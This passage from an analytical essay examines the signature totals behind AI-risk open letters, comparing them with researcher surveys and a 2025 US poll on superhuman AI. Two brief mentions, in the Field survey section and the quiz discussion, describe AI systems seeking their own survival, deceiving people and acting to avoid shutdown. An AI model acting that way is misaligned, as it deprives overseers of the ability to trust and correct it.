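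The pause letter's early totals are also inconsistent. The letter had over 1,100 names on 29 March 2023, and Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* gave about 1,800 on 1 April. But on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute had already claimed more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors. The institute had stopped displaying new names while it checked them, so the public list lagged behind the institute's count.

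The Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* later put the total at over 33,700, more than the 31,810 the Future of Life Institute now lists, and called all the signers "experts". They can't all have been experts, because anyone could sign.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement had 376 published names the day after its launch, but its page shows no total. Someone helping the organisers explained online that they published only names above "a certain bar", because they thought this would give the statement more authority. Comparing totals would make the extinction statement look like the least popular of the three texts, but its count is low because its organisers were the most selective about whose names they published.

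### False names and missing names

Before the embargo on the pause letter lifted, Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. When Gorrell asked the institute about the two names for *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Anthony Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that his colleagues had removed them and tightened their checks. After the letter became public, Altman's name reappeared, and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared as well. Several people working in AI told Gorrell that they "didn't trust any of it".

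A few dozen false names barely change a total of 31,810, but they matter because pranksters add famous names, and most readers look only at those.

The Future of Life Institute now requires signers to confirm an email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review each name before publication. It marks a signature as verified only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or can link to a public declaration. These checks should keep out most fake celebrity signatures. But a confirmed email address shows only that the signer has access to it, and the institute's count of 1,800 chief executives could include people who run one-employee companies.

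The Center for AI Safety's stricter checks caused the opposite problem. Some signers didn't notice the message asking them to confirm a work email address, so the organisers made it more prominent. One supporter complained that the center had published no new names since at least a day before the launch. He argued that this mattered because a worried academic is unlikely to work with Geoffrey Hinton but might well work with a nearby colleague who had signed. The organisers promised to publish the remaining noteworthy names within days.

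These checks may explain why Mowshowitz, who says he signed, is missing from the center's list. He may not have met the standard for publication, or may never have confirmed his address.

### Who heard about the texts, and from whom

The organisers started with people they could reach and hoped that famous signers would attract others, rather than sampling at random from a list of AI researchers as a pollster would. This is a good way to run a campaign, but it means that the signatures are not independent of each other. If a professor signs and persuades nine members of her laboratory to sign, the list gains ten names, but they are much weaker evidence of opinion in the field than the signatures of ten strangers would be.

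Making the list longer doesn't make it representative. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million replies to a poll and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won 46 of the 48 states. The magazine had found many of its voters through telephone directories and car registrations, and people who cared enough to reply were different from those who didn't.

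The Future of Life Institute asked its newsletter subscribers to sign the superintelligence statement. The newsletter had over 60,000 subscribers, nearly as many people as had signed by then. There is no way to tell how many subscribers signed, but people who subscribe to a newsletter about the dangers of AI are more worried about AI than the average person. Ekō's supporters were probably more hostile to large companies than average.

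Money helps determine who hears about an open letter. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute's first research programme in 2015. In 2021 the institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, far more than Musk is known to have given it. A gift of that size lets an organisation employ dozens of people, pay for polls and run campaigns for years without having to please any particular donor.

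Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022. Moskovitz signed the organisation's extinction statement. His signature is hardly independent evidence, since he helps to fund the organisation, though there is nothing improper about his agreeing with it. The funding also doesn't show that other signers were insincere. It mostly affects which opinions get collected, because a researcher who thinks AI is going fine has no equally well-funded list to sign.

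### What surveys of researchers found

Surveys can reach people who would never sign anything, including company staff who fear for their careers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers from this period in autumn 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%.

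Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

These results suggest that the extinction statement did not exaggerate how common the worry was. Andrew Ng had cited a colleague's view that a quiet majority of people in AI did not share the concerns of a loud minority. The quiet majority was optimistic, but a large part of it was also worried. Someone who expects AI to go well and puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could reasonably sign the extinction statement or ignore it, so the list can't show how many such people there are.

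The pause letter is more misleading. With Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the list, it can easily look as if the field wanted to slow down, when it was about evenly split. When Grace and her colleagues asked what pace of AI progress would make people most optimistic about the future, roughly 35% chose a slower pace than the current one and 38% a faster one.

The survey also has a selection problem, since about 85% of the people it contacted did not reply. If none of the nonrespondents would have given a 10% chance of disaster, the true share could be as low as 6%. If all of them would have, it could be over 90%. Neither extreme is believable, but a reader can calculate them for the survey and not for a list of signatures. The survey is also old. Its respondents were thinking about GPT-4, and their answers are weak evidence of what researchers think after the events of 2026.

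Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out. Even if Field had chosen the experts at random, the 78% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points because the sample is so small.

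The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences, in the second half of 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But more than half of each group worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much.

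Many people seem to expect great benefits from AI and also want stricter rules, but they have had little reason to sign any of the three texts. This combination of views hardly appears in the debate about the letters, where people who expect great benefits usually oppose regulation and people who want regulation usually talk about danger.

### The 2025 poll

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of the American public three days before the superintelligence statement. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm questioned 2,000 adults through text messages and an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, then weighted the answers to match the population. It gave a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, which covers random sampling error but not the effects of leading questions or of missing people who never answer such polls.

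The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. It also reports that 73% supported robust regulation and 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development".

The 64% combines two opinions. Transformer reported that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% thought developers should go ahead only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. The 34% hold a view close to the superintelligence statement, while the 30% are closer to the permanent ban that Bernie Sanders later proposed. Adding the two groups together is fair if the question is whether to build superhuman AI now. But Hardin wrote in the statement's press release that the 64% wanted "scientific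 agreement" first, which describes at most the 34%.

The pollsters tried to be balanced by first showing people a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" according to its supporters and "extreme risks" according to its critics. The description also said that many researchers thought the step from expert-level to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. People then rated lists of benefits, such as ending disease, and of risks, including human extinction. Thinking about extinction may make people answer more cautiously, though the promise of a cure for ageing might have the opposite effect.

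Two-thirds of respondents said that potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the 23% may believe that a risk of extinction is no reason to stop, but others presumably meant that extinction would be bad.

The question also doesn't measure whether people think extinction is likely. Someone who thinks it extremely unlikely can still agree that it would be a good reason not to build something. When YouGov asked in March 2025 whether people were concerned that AI could end the human race, only 37% said yes.

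The 73% is the share that supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents judged each approach separately, so they could support more than one. Regulation "like software" was also among the three most popular approaches, ahead of an immediate pause, which 64% supported. More than a third of adults must therefore have supported both heavy regulation and regulation like software, although most software is released without anyone's approval. The poll is good evidence that Americans want AI companies to follow some rules, but weak evidence about how strict they want the rules to be.

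The institute also reported that people who knew more about AI wanted tighter safeguards. Among people who scored highly on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe this are more worried about AI, so part of the link comes from the design of the quiz. People who described themselves as experts, and people who worked in technology, were more open to letting companies decide.

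Still, the poll reached people who rarely appear on the lists. Over a quarter of those who opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions had never used an AI tool, and more than half said they knew little or nothing about AI. Their politics resembled those of the population as a whole, which suggests that the mix of left and right at the top of the 2025 list reflected more than skillful recruitment.

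Other polls show how much wording matters. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on some AI research, in more neutral language than YouGov had recently used. It found 51% in favour, compared with 58% to 61% in YouGov's polling.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) tested several wordings on 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Most preferred measures to deploy AI safely over an outright ban or no rules. This may be consistent with the earlier poll, because someone who wants developers to prove that superhuman AI is safe before building it could call that a ban or a safety measure, and might choose whichever the pollster offered.

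### Why 5% in favour does not mean 95% against

When the superintelligence statement came out, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, but the remaining 95% held very different opinions.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is controllable and safe | 34% |
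| Views the pollsters classed as ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else, such as people who were not sure | About 4% |

Tegmark's 95% includes the 11% who were happy for companies to develop superhuman AI in the normal way. Bryson Gillette, the pollster, counted these people and the other 5% as supporting development "under current conditions". That puts acceptance of the status quo at 16%, about three times the institute's figure. The 95% also includes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure, and these people can't be counted as opposed.

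The 5% figure also depends on the question. In the section where people could support several approaches, 39% of those with low quiz scores supported "unrestricted development". Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so the low scorers who supported it were about 6% of all respondents. Supporters in the other groups would raise the figure further.

The question also didn't mention a race. Someone can want developers to take care and still want America to build superhuman AI before China does. In the same poll, 59% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop it. Many of those respondents must be among Tegmark's 95%, and some must be among the 64% who opposed building it under current conditions.
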